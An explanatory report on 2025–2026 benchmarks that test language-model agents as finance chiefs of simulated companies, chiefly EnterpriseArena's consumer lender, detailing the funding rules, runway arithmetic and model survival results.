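# Language model agents as company operators: what benchmarks show about managing money under financial stress

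## What does it mean to put a language model in charge of a company's money?

A language model is an AI system that reads and produces text; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Since early 2025, several research groups have put language models in charge of simulated companies, and lately a few real ones, and recorded whether the money lasted. The businesses range from a single vending machine to a consumer lender with 5,000 borrowers. Whoever runs a company's finances has to pay this month's bills, keep a reserve for a bad year, and raise outside money before it runs out. The researchers want to know whether a model can do this over months or years of simulated time with nobody correcting it.

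### One month at a simulated lender

A language model only produces text, so it needs software to turn some of its output into actions, such as paying a bill. The model and this software together are an *agent*. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test in which the model runs a vending machine, describes the simplest version as a loop in which the model calls a tool, gets the result back, and calls another. Each request is a *tool call*, such as checking the bank balance or emailing a supplier. The software that supplies the tools, instructions and memory is the *harness*. People who quote scores tend to forget the harness, but testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

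*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnterpriseArena, a simulator in which the model is the chief financial officer of a lender that starts with $15M in cash. Each month the agent may make up to 20 tool calls to check the balance, read company records, look up market data or run a forecast. It must then take exactly one action: ask for outside money, close the books, or pass. The simulator then advances a month, and the harness wipes the conversation. Only a notepad carries over. The agent sees its five latest notes and can search the older ones.

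OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Han and colleagues tested in March 2026, made nine tool calls in the opening month of one run. It checked the bank balance, made five requests for company documents, looked up two interest rates and ran a forecast. The cash flow statement showed that the company, a lender, had generated $170,000 in cash from operations over the previous twelve months, while it lent out $65.9M and got back only $13.8M of principal. The forecast, run on its default assumptions, projected that cash would rise from $15M to $30.6M within a year. GPT-5.4 then moved on to the next month without taking any other action.

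A *run* is one play of the simulation, and the *horizon* is the simulated time a full run covers, here 132 months. A run stops early if the company goes bankrupt, and the *survival rate* is the share of runs that reach the end. What the agent writes about its own performance doesn't affect the survival rate. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a booked flight when the database holds no reservation; for a company, the record to check is the balance.

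Results also depend on chance, because the simulator draws some events at random. A *seed* is the number that fixes those draws. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), in which the agent runs a software start-up, gives different parts of the simulator their own random number generators. With the same seed, market research therefore reveals the same new customer groups in the same order, whatever the agent does elsewhere. Two runs with the same seed can still end very differently because the agents make different decisions, but neither agent faces easier conditions. Han and colleagues used new random draws for every run and gave each model five runs, so some of the gap between two models in their results may be luck.

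### Profit, cash and the finance chief's problem

The figures GPT-5.4 pulled up show why a finance chief watches cash as well as profit. When a lender makes a $10,000 loan, the cash leaves that day, but the accounts record no loss because the borrower's promise to repay counts as an asset. The interest counts as income as it builds up, even before the borrower pays it. A fast-growing lender can therefore look more profitable every quarter while it runs out of cash.

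Accountants distinguish *liquidity*, the ability to pay what is due now, from *solvency*, which means owning more than one owes. A lender with $60M of sound loans, $40M of debts and nothing in the bank is solvent but cannot make payroll. EnterpriseArena's instructions to the model refer to long-term solvency, but a run ends when cash falls below zero, which is a test of liquidity. CEO-Bench has the same rule.

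The gap between profit and cash can last for years. Largay and Stickney (1980), in *Cash Flows, Ratio Analysis and the W.T. Grant Company Bankruptcy*, examined the accounts of an American retail chain that failed in 1975. As late as 1973, investors were paying nearly 20 times earnings for its shares. Yet through that year its operations had used more cash than they brought in. Net income plus depreciation, which the financial press called "cash flow", had stayed fairly steady and gave no warning. Largay and Stickney argue that a careful reader of the cash figures could have seen trouble as much as ten years ahead. They had the benefit of hindsight, however, and one case cannot show how common the pattern is.

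A company can lose money for a long time without going bankrupt. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which simulates markets of eight competing firms, 145 of 216 firms ended worth less than when they started, but only 16 went bankrupt.

Two numbers sum up the immediate danger. The *burn rate* is the cash a company loses per month, and the *runway* is the number of months its cash will last at that rate:

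runway = cash ÷ burn rate

A company with $15M in the bank that burns $2M a month has a runway of 7.5 months. In EnterpriseArena, new money takes one to six months to arrive. If the company requests it at the start of month 1, while it still has the full $15M, the money arrives in time even if it takes six months. If the company waits two months, the money may not arrive until the end of month 8, when the company would be $1M short. So the finance chief has to act while the balance still looks healthy, and even earlier if investors might refuse. The burn rate can also change, and at $3M a month the same $15M lasts only five months.

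A company can raise outside money through equity or debt. *Equity* is money from selling new shares. If the company has 10.5 million shares worth $10 each and sells 1.5 million more, it raises $15M that it doesn't have to repay, but the original owners' share falls from 100% to 87.5%. This loss of share is called *dilution*. *Debt* is borrowed money. If the company borrows the $15M at 8% a year, the owners keep their full share, but interest adds $100,000 to each month's burn. Either way, cash doubles to $30M. The runway is then 15 months with equity and a little over 14 with debt, and a company that borrowed must still repay the $15M at the end of the loan.

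All these calculations assume that the finance chief knows the company's financial position, which can't be determined from raw records alone. Bills arrive late, customers pay only part of what they owe, and departments' figures conflict. *Book closing* means reconciling a period's records into accurate statements of income, assets and debts, and cash. In EnterpriseArena, an agent can take only one action a month, so if it closes the books, it must wait until a later month to ask for money.

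### Spare cash, and what distress does to decisions

Most companies keep some cash in reserve rather than relying on raising money whenever they need it. Economists explain this by a *precautionary motive*. Investors and lenders know less about a company than its managers do, so they may charge a lot for funding, or refuse it, when the company needs it most. A cash reserve protects the company against that risk, but the company gives up the return it could have earned by investing the money.

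In the standard study, *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?*, Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009) found that the average ratio of cash to assets at American industrial firms more than doubled between 1980 and 2006, by which point the average firm could have paid off all its debt with its cash. The reasons included riskier cash flows, less inventory, fewer unpaid customer bills and more spending on research. These findings don't establish a single correct reserve, especially for a lender, which also needs cash to make loans, but they do indicate that a company should hold more cash when its income is less predictable.

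When a company owes more than it has, the interests of its owners and lenders can conflict. Suppose a company owes $10M at the end of the year and has $8M. If it does nothing, the lenders take the $8M and the owners get nothing. Suppose it could instead invest all $8M in a project that returns $14M half the time and nothing the other half. The project is a bad one because it turns $8M into $7M on average, but the owners should still want it. They keep $4M if it succeeds and lose nothing further if it fails, an expected gain of $2M, while the lenders' expected payment drops from $8M to $5M. Economists call this *risk-shifting*. *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016) describes the same asymmetry before testing whether real firms act on it.

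Studies disagree on whether firms take more investment risk as they approach financial distress. Using 40 years of data, Eisdorfer (2008, *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*) found that distressed firms invest more when volatility is high, and that their investments create less value in uncertain times, as the theory predicts. Gilje studied changes in debt levels that firms had not chosen and found that firms cut investment risk as distress came closer. These cuts were most common at firms with bank loans, short-term debt and tight covenants (loan conditions that give the lender power if the borrower breaks them).

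*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) offers a way to reconcile the two by studying industrial firms hit by hurricanes. Moderately distressed firms moved into riskier, less valuable business, but the most distressed did not, because they had already broken covenants and their creditors had intervened. This suggests that distressed firms are tempted to take bad risks, and that whether they do depends largely on whether anyone has the power to stop them.

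A simulator can recreate the temptation through its scoring. EnterpriseArena gives every bankrupt run a score of zero, however large the debts it leaves behind. An agent with a month of cash left is therefore in roughly the same position as the owners in the example. Borrowing at a terrible rate might save its score and cannot make it worse. A desperate late bet in a run's record may be sensible under the scoring rule, even where a real creditor would be appalled, though this does not show that any model reasons that way.

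### Three kinds of financial test

Most financial tests of AI require an answer or a document and don't involve the risk of running out of money. *Finch*, for example, has 172 finance and accounting tasks drawn from the spreadsheets and emails of Enron and other financial institutions. Each task starts afresh, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the next. In *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to question a simulated investor about what strategy the investor wants, find its own data on the web, and test the strategy on past prices. This is much closer to client work, but the output is still a set of files.

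In trading tests, the agent buys and sells securities in live markets or in a replay of old ones, so it can lose money. But Han and colleagues compared six earlier finance tests with their own and found that the agent's earlier actions did not change how the world developed in any of the six. What the agent buys on Monday does not affect share prices on Tuesday, and the agent can usually sell what it bought.

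This report covers tests in which the agent commits a company's own resources over time. Only part of a benchmark may qualify. *EnterpriseBench* (2026), for example, starts with finance questions and goes on to interactive company decisions, so this report covers only the later part.

Such commitments are binding, so the company must pay interest on a loan every month, even if the loan was a bad idea. The effects of decisions also come late. In CEO-Bench, research takes days to weeks, and a poor product later leads to cancelled subscriptions and a worse reputation. By then the agent has made many other decisions and may struggle to tell which of them did the harm.

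The agent also can't see much of the company's true state, a condition researchers call *partial observability*. The CEO-Bench agent never sees how satisfied its customers are or how much they would pay. It has to infer both from cancellations, support records and social media posts.

Above all, bankruptcy ends the run, so an agent can make sound decisions nearly all the time and still fail most of its runs. A company that runs out of cash in month 40 of 132 gets no credit for the first 39 months and no chance at the last 92, whereas a student who gets one answer in a hundred wrong still scores 99%. If an agent ran a 1% risk of bankruptcy each month, independently of the other months, it would survive all 132 with probability 0.99¹³², or about 27%. To survive nine times in ten, it would have to keep the monthly risk below roughly 1 in 1,250.

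### The main tests, February 2025 to December 2026

- **February 2025:** Vending-Bench, by Backlund and Petersson of the research company Andon Labs: one vending machine.
- **Later in 2025:** Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*: a vending business over a simulated year.
- **March 2026:** EnterpriseArena, by Han and colleagues: the finances of a consumer lender over 132 months.
- **March 2026:** *RetailBench*: one supermarket with limited cash.
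- **April 2026:** *YC-Bench*: a start-up with rising costs and some hostile clients.
- **June 2026:** *CoffeeBench*, by Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues: six firms trading along a coffee supply chain for 90 days.
- **June 2026:** CEO-Bench, by Chen and colleagues: a subscription-software start-up over 500 days.
- **August 2026:** *Business Arena*, by Pan, Lian and colleagues: a shop that buys and sells across borders.
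- **August 2026:** *E-Commerce Bench*: an online business over a simulated year.
- **September 2026:** CEO Arena, by Yan and colleagues: eight firms competing in one market for 500 days.
- **September 2026:** *EnterpriseBench*: finance questions followed by interactive company decisions.
- **December 2026:** Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench: real businesses of the models' own devising, with $1,000 each to start, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

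## How does a simulator test the work of a finance chief?

In EnterpriseArena, Han and colleagues reduce the finance chief's job to a monthly choice between raising money, closing the books and passing. The choice is difficult because of the rules behind it, which determine how often a request for money succeeds, how much arrives and how long the company waits. The paper gives exact numbers for most of these rules, so a reader could rebuild much of the simulator.

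### The company and its monthly routine

At the start, the lender has $15M in cash and about $50M in loans to 5,000 borrowers, who owe an average of $10,000 each. It has no debt, and its 10.5 million shares are priced at $10 each. The lender starts to receive interest on a new loan a month after paying out the cash. Han and colleagues based the company's opening documents on PayPal's annual report, which they altered and anonymised.

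The agent has four tools for finding out how the company is doing:

- a check of the bank balance
- access to company documents, such as financial statements, the ledger, supplier contracts and board papers
- market data, such as interest rates and share valuations
- a cash flow forecast

The limit of 20 calls a month covers all four together. It is loose (GPT-5.4's thorough opening month took nine calls), but the agent still has to decide what is worth looking up and when to check it again.

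The forecast needs the most care because its result depends on assumptions that the agent can change. In GPT-5.4's run, the default assumptions were a lending rate of 6% and growth of 0.89% a month, which produced a forecast of a shrinking loan book and growing cash. In the company's records, however, new lending was far ahead of repayments. A good finance chief would notice the mismatch and rerun the forecast with different assumptions, but the simulator doesn't require an agent to do so.

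The limit of one action a month is stricter than real life, where an accounting team can finish the month's accounts while the finance chief talks to investors. The limit tests how well an agent sets priorities, and an agent does worse if it insists on perfect information or never checks any information at all.

The agent starts each month with a blank conversation, so it has to use the notepad to pass information from one month to the next. Writing and searching notes doesn't count towards the 20 calls, and the agent can tag notes with words such as "cash" or "fundraising" to find them later. If it writes one note a month, its note about a funding request will have just dropped off the list of the five latest when the slowest money comes in. An agent that keeps good records will repeat the important facts in each new note or search its notes regularly.

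Han and colleagues used a common agent design called ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each tool call or action.

### How the company gets money

To request funds, the agent chooses equity or debt and names an amount. The simulator then draws the outcome at random:

probability of success = market factor × company factor

The market factor reflects conditions outside the company. For equity, it depends on the VIX, an index of how sharply investors expect share prices to move. For debt, it depends on US interest rates and government bond yields. An agent that follows the market data can try to raise money while conditions are good, even before the company needs it.

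Investors become less willing to fund the company after each successful equity round, so the agent has to ration its rounds. For equity, the company factor is 0.75ⁿ, where n is the number of equity rounds that have already succeeded. If the market factor is 0.8, the first request has an 80% chance of success. The chance falls to 60% after one successful round, 45% after two, and 34% after three.

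However, the formula has no term for the size of the request. A request for $40M is as likely to succeed as one for $4M, and if it succeeds, it reduces the chances of later requests by the same amount. Under these rules, it makes sense to raise a few large rounds. Real investors would examine the larger request much more closely, so an agent could learn a lesson that doesn't apply to a real company.

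For debt, the company factor depends on leverage, L, which is the company's debt divided by its equity:

company factor = 1 − 1.5 × (L − 0.5), kept between 0 and 1

No penalty applies while debt is at most half of equity. The factor falls to 0.25 when debt equals equity (L = 1) and to zero when L is about 1.17, at which point the company can no longer borrow.

Raising equity can improve a company's chance of getting a loan. Take a company with $60M of debt and $60M of equity. Its L is 1, so even in a perfect credit market it has only a 25% chance of another loan. If it first raises $30M of equity, L falls to 0.67 and the chance rises to 75%. An agent that treats equity and debt as unrelated will miss this. Deciding how much of each to raise, and in what order, is a large part of a real finance chief's job, and these formulas test it fairly well.

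A successful request brings in between 70% and 100% of the amount requested, with every value in that range equally likely, so an agent that must have $15M should ask for about $21.5M. The money arrives one to six whole months later, with each delay equally likely, and the agent learns the outcome only then.

The base interest rate on a loan is the yield on two-year US government bonds plus the extra yield that investors demand from companies with a middling credit rating. In the first month of GPT-5.4's run, these were 0.55% and 1.50%, for a total of 2.05%, which is a low rate for a small consumer lender. If the company's leverage (L) is above 0.5, the rate rises by 5 percentage points for each full point of L above that level. A company with L = 1 would pay 2.5 points more, or 4.55%.

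Han and colleagues give conflicting accounts of when the agent learns the interest rate on a loan, so anyone who rebuilds the simulator has to choose one. In their text, the rate depends on market conditions when the money arrives, so a company that applies when rates are low may end up paying more. The agent takes on that risk and should leave room for it. In their table of funding rules, the agent can see the rate when it makes the request, which lets it compare the cost of the loan with the alternatives before it commits.

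### When to ask

The delay does more than any other rule to separate good planning from bad. A worked example shows how much.

Suppose every request has a 50% chance of success, as it would with a market factor of two-thirds and one earlier equity round. Suppose also that the company can have several requests pending at once, that any one of them would bring in enough money, and that the agent makes a new request every month until the cash runs out.

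An agent that starts with three months of cash left gets three attempts. The first saves the company if it succeeds and the delay is three months or less, which has a probability of 1/2 × 3/6 = 1/4. A month later the delay must be two months or less, so the probability is 1/2 × 2/6 = 1/6. In the last month it is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. The company fails only if all three attempts fail:

3/4 × 5/6 × 11/12 = 0.573

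So money arrives in time with a probability of about 43%.

Starting with seven months of cash adds four earlier attempts. With seven or six months left, any delay is short enough, and each attempt works with probability 1/2. With five months left the figure is 1/2 × 5/6 = 5/12, and with four it is 1/2 × 4/6 = 1/3. The probability that all seven attempts fail is:

1/2 × 1/2 × 7/12 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 11/12 = 0.056

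As a check, the first four factors multiply to 0.097 and the last three to the earlier 0.573, and 0.097 × 0.573 = 0.056. So the money has about a 94% chance of arriving in time. Starting four months earlier cuts the risk of failure by a factor of ten.

An agent that asks for funding for seven months uses up all its actions in that time, so it closes no books. It will probably also end up with more money than it needed and worse odds for its next equity round.

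The example is too generous if the company can have only one request pending at a time. *Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used EnterpriseArena to test a method of giving agents step-by-step guidance, and in one of its runs the simulator applied such a rule. An agent using Grok 4.1 Fast had asked for $20M of equity in month 32. A month later, with $683,000 left, it asked for a $10M loan, and the simulator rejected the loan request because the equity request was still pending.

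The odds under that rule depend on how soon the company hears about a refusal. Take the strict reading, in which a refusal also takes one to six months to come back. Write P(r) for the probability of getting money in time with r months of cash left. Each delay d has a probability of 1/6. Half the time the request succeeds, and otherwise the company starts again with r − d months left:

P(r) = 1/6 × the sum, over each d from 1 to 6 that is no larger than r, of [1/2 + 1/2 × P(r − d)]

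With no cash left, P(0) = 0. With one month left, P(1) = 1/6 × 1/2, or about 8%, and the other values can be calculated one by one.

| Months of cash left at the first request | Several requests may be pending | Only one may be pending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 24% | 17% |
| 3 | 43% | 27% |
| 4 | 62% | 38% |
| 5 | 78% | 49% |
| 6 | 89% | 62% |
| 7 | 94% | 67% |
| 12 | over 99% | 87% |

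An agent limited to one request at a time would have to start about 17 months ahead to reach the original 94%. If refusals came back within a month, the figures would be much closer to the first column of results, at 92% for seven months and 35% for three. So whether a seven-month reserve is comfortable or risky can depend on a small detail of the rules.

All these figures assume the odds stay the same from month to month. In a downturn, investors become more reluctant just as borrowers fall behind on their payments, so the cash runs out sooner than the agent expected. An agent that waits for clear signs of trouble would do worse than the table suggests.

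### One economic history, with noise on top

Each month the simulator adds random noise to four of the company's figures. It draws the noise from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and keeps most of the results within set limits.

| Figure | Standard deviation of the noise | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin (revenue left after direct costs) | 2 | 10 to 80 |
| EBITDA margin (revenue left after operating costs, before interest, tax and depreciation) | 1.5 | 0 to 60 |
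| Growth in the number of users | 0.5 | none |
| Collection rate (share of money due that the company receives) | 4 points, around a fixed 97% | 85% to 100% |

The noise tests whether an agent can tell a single bad month from a worsening trend. With these settings, the collection rate falls below 90% in about one month in 25 by chance alone, so one poor month isn't cause for alarm.

For the first three figures, the formula adds noise to the current value, but it doesn't specify whether the next month starts from the noisy value or from a clean one. If the shocks carried over, the standard deviation of gross margin would grow to about 23 points over 132 months, ignoring the limits, instead of staying at 2.

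Outside the company, economic growth, inflation, unemployment, interest rates and share valuations follow real monthly US data from January 2015 to December 2025, with the identifying details removed. The paper's text mentions models that move between expansion, neutral and recession phases, but the table of settings gives a single fixed path. Every agent therefore faces the same good and bad years in the same order in every run.

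Running every model through the same decade makes comparisons between them fairer, but five runs, or even five hundred, still sample only one decade. An agent that did well might have a sound approach to uncertainty, or one that happened to suit low interest rates followed by a pandemic and a rise in inflation. Running the same company through other periods, real or invented, would show which.

Models may also have memorised this history. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) argues that any test on past releases of headline US figures is open to memorisation, because models' training data contains so much about them. Removing names and dates helps only partly. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), which deals with forecasts about individual firms, anonymising a text removes some cues but leaves subtler ones that can still lead the model to what it has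 memorised. EnterpriseArena's series include the market panic of March 2020, in about month 63, and a model that recognised the run-up to it could raise money early. The instructions also give the agent a current date each month, and if that were the real date, removing the other details would achieve little.

There is no sign that any model exploited this, and the low survival rates suggest that it didn't help much. A researcher could check directly by showing a model the first few years of EnterpriseArena's anonymised figures and asking which country and years they come from. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* uses a similar test to measure recall, giving a model only a firm's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and seeing whether it still predicts a direction for the outcome.

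### How the simulator scores a run

A run that reaches month 132 receives a score in dollars:

score = 5 × revenue over the last 12 months + final cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls

Han and colleagues took the multiple of 5 from typical valuations of financial technology companies, and set the charge for tool calls after consulting enterprise experts. A company with $12M in yearly revenue and $40M in cash, whose agent made 400 tool calls, would score $60M + $40M − $2M = $98M. The formula doesn't subtract the company's debts.

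The revenue term rewards growth, and the cash term rewards keeping a reserve. The charge for tools is meant to stop agents from looking up everything every month. An agent that used all 20 calls in each of the 132 months would make 2,640 calls and lose $13.2M, nearly as much as the company's opening cash. Checking the bank balance once a month costs only $660,000 over the run, so agents can afford to do it. GPT-5.4 wrote in one late month that the score rewarded revenue and cash, which suggests that the agents knew at least the outline of the formula and could plan for it.

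### Later versions of the test

Han and colleagues have since revised their paper to cover 23 models instead of 11 and four agent frameworks instead of one. They report that 15.4% of runs survived. The revised abstract describes the same kind of company over the same 132 months, with the same choice between equity and debt and no mention of a change in the rules.

The version that Lu and colleagues describe differs from the rules of March 2026. It has three scheduled crises that the agent doesn't know about in advance. The share of loans that borrowers repay drops from 98% to 90% in month 32, to 60% in month 59, and to 40% in month 112. A cap that depends on the economy and the company's health limits how much the company can raise in one request. This closes the loophole of asking for one enormous round. Closing the books is the main action that moves the simulation to the next month, so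 it is more a routine step than a choice.

Lu and colleagues don't say whether these rules come from the revised benchmark or from their own set-up. The worst months look far harder than in the original, where the collection rate never falls below 85%, assuming that rate means the same as their repayment rate. They also changed the scoring to average each run's monthly scores up to the point where it ends, so a company that goes bankrupt in month 100 can still score well. They ran each set-up 50 times, against five runs per model in the original, so luck affects their results less. Survival rates from the two versions shouldn't be compared directly, because the tasks differ.

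### What the simulated job leaves out

The agent in EnterpriseArena can't choose to lend less, and this is the most important limit on its actions. A lender that is running short of cash can approve fewer loans, make smaller ones, or turn away riskier borrowers, all of which work faster than raising equity. The agent can use the forecast tool to see what would happen if the loan book grew by 3% a month or not at all, but it can't change that growth. It can't cut costs either. A real finance chief would usually try both before selling shares on bad terms.

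The agent also cannot negotiate with the company's existing creditors. Companies in trouble often ask for more time, or for a waiver when they break a loan condition. Lenders can then demand changes in how the company is run. Aretz and colleagues suggested in their study of hurricane-hit firms that this power may be what keeps the most distressed companies from gambling. Under the simulator's funding rules, lenders react to a weak company only by refusing new loans or charging more for them.

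Han and colleagues acknowledge some of the gaps. The agent works alone, without a board that might question its plan or department heads who want money for other things. Single funding requests often fail, but the simulator doesn't model funding droughts that last for years or a complete market freeze, when no company can raise money at any price. Lu and colleagues' third crisis comes close to a freeze because it sharply lowers the cap on new funding while most borrowers have stopped repaying.

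The simulated job is easier than the real one in that there is no board to persuade or market freeze to live through. But the lack of control over lending and costs makes it harder, because a company that has left its fundraising too late has no other way to save itself. Survival is still possible, since two finance professionals who played the simulation with the same tools and actions both kept the company alive to the end. EnterpriseArena is best read as a test of one part of the job, noticing a cash shortage many months ahead and raising money before it arrives.

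## Did the models keep the simulated lender solvent?

The models usually failed to keep the lender solvent. In the first EnterpriseArena results, from March 2026, Han and colleagues report that 16% of runs reached the end of the 132 months without running out of cash. The figure in their larger revised study was similar, at 15.4%. Results varied widely by model. One small model kept the lender solvent in 80% of its runs, while five others never did.

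The table gives the March results. The last number in a name such as Qwen3.5-9B is the model's size in billions of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training.

| Model (March 2026) | Runs survived | Average life (months) | Money raised per run | Tool calls per month | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | $92.4M | 2.2 | $78.8M |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 | $61.9M | 1.2 | $26.1M |
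| GLM-5 | 20% | 69 | $73.0M | 3.3 | $29.2M |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 63 | $31.3M | 3.1 | $20.0M |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 68 | $26.7M | 1.4 | $16.1M |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | $25.9M | 3.9 | $16.0M |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 50 | $11.4M | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0% | 50 | $9.1M | 1.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 43 | $5.5M | 4.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | $1.7M | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 38 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |

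Gemini's 50% survival rate probably reflects one success in two runs. It can't come from five runs, because half of five isn't a whole number. If one run scored zero and the other $52.2M, the mean would be $26.1M and the standard deviation $36.9M, close to the published $26.1M and $36.8M. One full run and one bankruptcy near month 61 would also match the published average lifespan of 96 months and its standard deviation of 49. Four runs could produce the same numbers, but only if the two survivors' scores and the two bankruptcy dates happened to be the right distances apart.

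The headline survival rate of 16% seems to leave out Gemini, because eight of the other 50 runs survived, which is exactly 16%. Including Gemini's two runs would make it nine of 52, or 17%. The last row of the original table gives an average survival rate of 26%, but that average counts the human players as a twelfth model.

### When the money ran out

Most of the bankruptcies came between months 40 and 60. Han and colleagues attribute this to outside conditions turning from favourable to adverse, but that explanation is incomplete. The simulator's economic data start in January 2015, so months 40 to 60 run from spring 2018 to the start of 2020. The US economy grew throughout that period, and the market panic over the pandemic came a couple of months later. Interest rates had risen, which hurts companies with debt, but most of the companies that failed had borrowed little or nothing.

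All nine companies that appear to have raised no outside money went bankrupt. Five were run by Llama-3.3-70B, which raised nothing in any of its runs. The other four were run by GPT-5.4, whose averages fit a single loan of about $8.5M in one run and nothing in the rest.

Their cash first rose from $15M to an average peak of about $39M. In the GPT-5.4 run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, the peak came at month 24. Much of the increase probably came from loan repayments. In a run with Qwen3.5-397B, outstanding loans fell from about $50M at the start to $27.5M by around month 21, as borrowers repaid old loans faster than the company made new ones. This raises cash for a while but leaves fewer loans to earn interest later. An agent that watched only the bank balance had no reason to worry during the first two years, which were the best time to raise money.

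Money raised separates the surviving models from the rest better than any other measure in the table. Every model that averaged more than $25M had at least one surviving run, and no model below $12M had any. This relationship is partly circular, because a company that lasts 132 months has three times as long to raise money as one that fails at month 43. Still, nine bankruptcies out of nine suggest that raising some money was necessary. Looking up information did not substitute for raising money, since DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B made the most tool calls per month and neither had a surviving run.

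### How one mistake led to the next

In the revision, Han and colleagues describe how failures of observation lead to badly timed actions and then to poorly sized funding requests. An agent that has lost track of its finances doesn't know it needs money, so it asks late. By then it needs a large sum quickly, and asking for the wrong amount can make the company fail. The first version traces two failures month by month, and they show how the early steps in this sequence happen.

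In month 0, the opening month, GPT-5.4 identified the risk, writing that "survival depends on moderating growth or raising capital soon". But it then relied on the optimistic default forecast and concluded that there was "no immediate survival need to raise capital this month". That was defensible as a decision about one month, but GPT-5.4 didn't return to the problem. It passed in each of the next 26 months. During that time it made seven balance checks and four forecasts, and in 15 of the months it made no tool calls.

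It also began to quote old balances as if they were current.

| Month | Cash GPT-5.4 quoted | Actual cash |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | $37.4M | $34.4M |
| 54 | $14.8M | $13.9M |
| 57 | $10.66M | $6.3M |
| 58 | $6.3M | $0.55M |

The company had nearly failed at month 34, when its cash fell to $1.9M. Cash then recovered to about $15M by month 52. GPT-5.4 made no tool calls in the last 11 months of the run. At month 58, with about $0.5M left, it described cash as healthy and wrote that the main thing was to avoid unnecessary fundraising. The balance fell below zero a month later. Because new funding takes time to arrive, checking the balance at month 58 would have been too late to help much, but monthly checks from month 52 would have shown the decline while there was still time to request funding.

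Qwen3.5-397B looked things up often and still failed. Between month 0 and month 33, it ran 45 forecasts and requested market data 46 times, but checked the bank balance only nine times. It didn't consult the company's financial documents, and it never closed the books.

Qwen3.5-397B also seems to have misunderstood the forecast tool. It compared assumed loan growth of 2% and 3% with the default of 0.89%, and from month 18 it treated 3% as the company's growth strategy, although entering 3% changed only the forecast. The actual loan book shrank from $29.3M to $28.3M and then to $27.5M while the agent kept running forecasts that assumed growth. It didn't check the bank balance from month 18 to month 24.

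By month 30, cash had been falling for months, faster than forecast. The agent ran three more forecasts that month and four the next, and changed its growth assumption to zero. It asked investors for money in month 33, with $261,000 left, but the company went bankrupt. Even if investors had been certain to agree, the money had only a one in six chance of arriving within a month.

Han and colleagues chose these two runs as examples, so they can't show how common each failure is. The totals support the first example, since GPT-5.4 passed in 99.1% of its months across all its runs. They give less support to the idea that Qwen3.5-397B failed because it didn't close the books. It never closed them in any run, yet one of its five companies survived. Claude Haiku 4.5 closed the books in about a quarter of its months and did no better, and Mistral-Small-24B closed them in a fifth of its months and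 never survived.

Errors in how much the models raised are easier to see in the averages. Llama-3-8B asked for money in 17% of its months, more than any other model, and 37% of its requests succeeded. Qwen3.5-9B asked in 13.5% of its months and succeeded 24% of the time. Yet Llama-3-8B raised less than a third as much. A rough calculation from the table gives about $6M per successful request for Llama-3-8B and about $24M for Qwen3.5-9B. Since a request's size doesn't affect its odds in this simulator, Llama-3-8B was using up its chances on requests too small to matter.

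Lu and colleagues found a cruder sizing error in their own version of the test. An agent using Grok 4.1 Fast, with a running summary of past events as its memory, recognized that it was running short of cash and wrote that it would raise $18M, but it entered the amount as 18. It did this in month 30 and again in month 32, then entered 20 for $20M later in month 32. The simulator rejected the first and last of these requests because an earlier request was still pending. Cash fell from $25.3M to $4.3M over the same period.

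### Does a bigger model do any better?

Han and colleagues conclude that larger models don't reliably outperform smaller ones, and in the first version of their paper they emphasize that Qwen3.5-9B beat a much larger model from the same family. The paper has no significance tests, so the ones below are calculated from its table.

One model surviving in four of five runs and the other in one of five is weak evidence that their chances of survival differ. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.21, meaning that if both models had the same chance of surviving, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five. With five runs each, the p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the models' survivals split 5–0, 5–1 or 4–0.

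Qwen3.5-9B does stand out from the whole field. It survived four of its five runs, while the other models together survived five of 47 (counting two for Gemini), which gives a p-value of about 0.002. But Qwen3.5-9B was singled out only after it did best, and the best of eleven models will look impressive even if all eleven are equally good. The simplest correction, multiplying by eleven, raises the p-value to about 0.02. So Qwen3.5-9B was probably better at this task than the typical model in the table.

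Qwen3.5-9B's small size is unlikely to explain its result. The only other small model, Llama-3-8B, survived one run in five, the same as the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, so without Qwen3.5-9B there is no sign that small models have an advantage.

The results can't rule out an advantage for large models either. A model with a true survival rate of 45% would still fail all five of its runs about one time in 20, so the tests could miss even a large benefit from size. The models also differ in age and training, and the makers of the three closed ones don't publish their sizes. The revision broadens the evidence to 23 models and four agent frameworks, but the claim is still only that no one has found a pattern.

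### Fifty runs instead of five

Lu and colleagues ran each model 50 times, which makes their survival rates more reliable, although their rules differ from those of March. These figures are for models working without added guidance.

| Model (September 2026) | Reached month 59 | Reached month 112 | Survived to month 132 | Tool calls per month | Money raised per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 52% | 44% | 0.13 | $152.1M |
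| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42% | 28% | 26% | 0.47 | $27.2M |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 8% | 6% | 0.89 | $21.8M |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18.94 | 0 |

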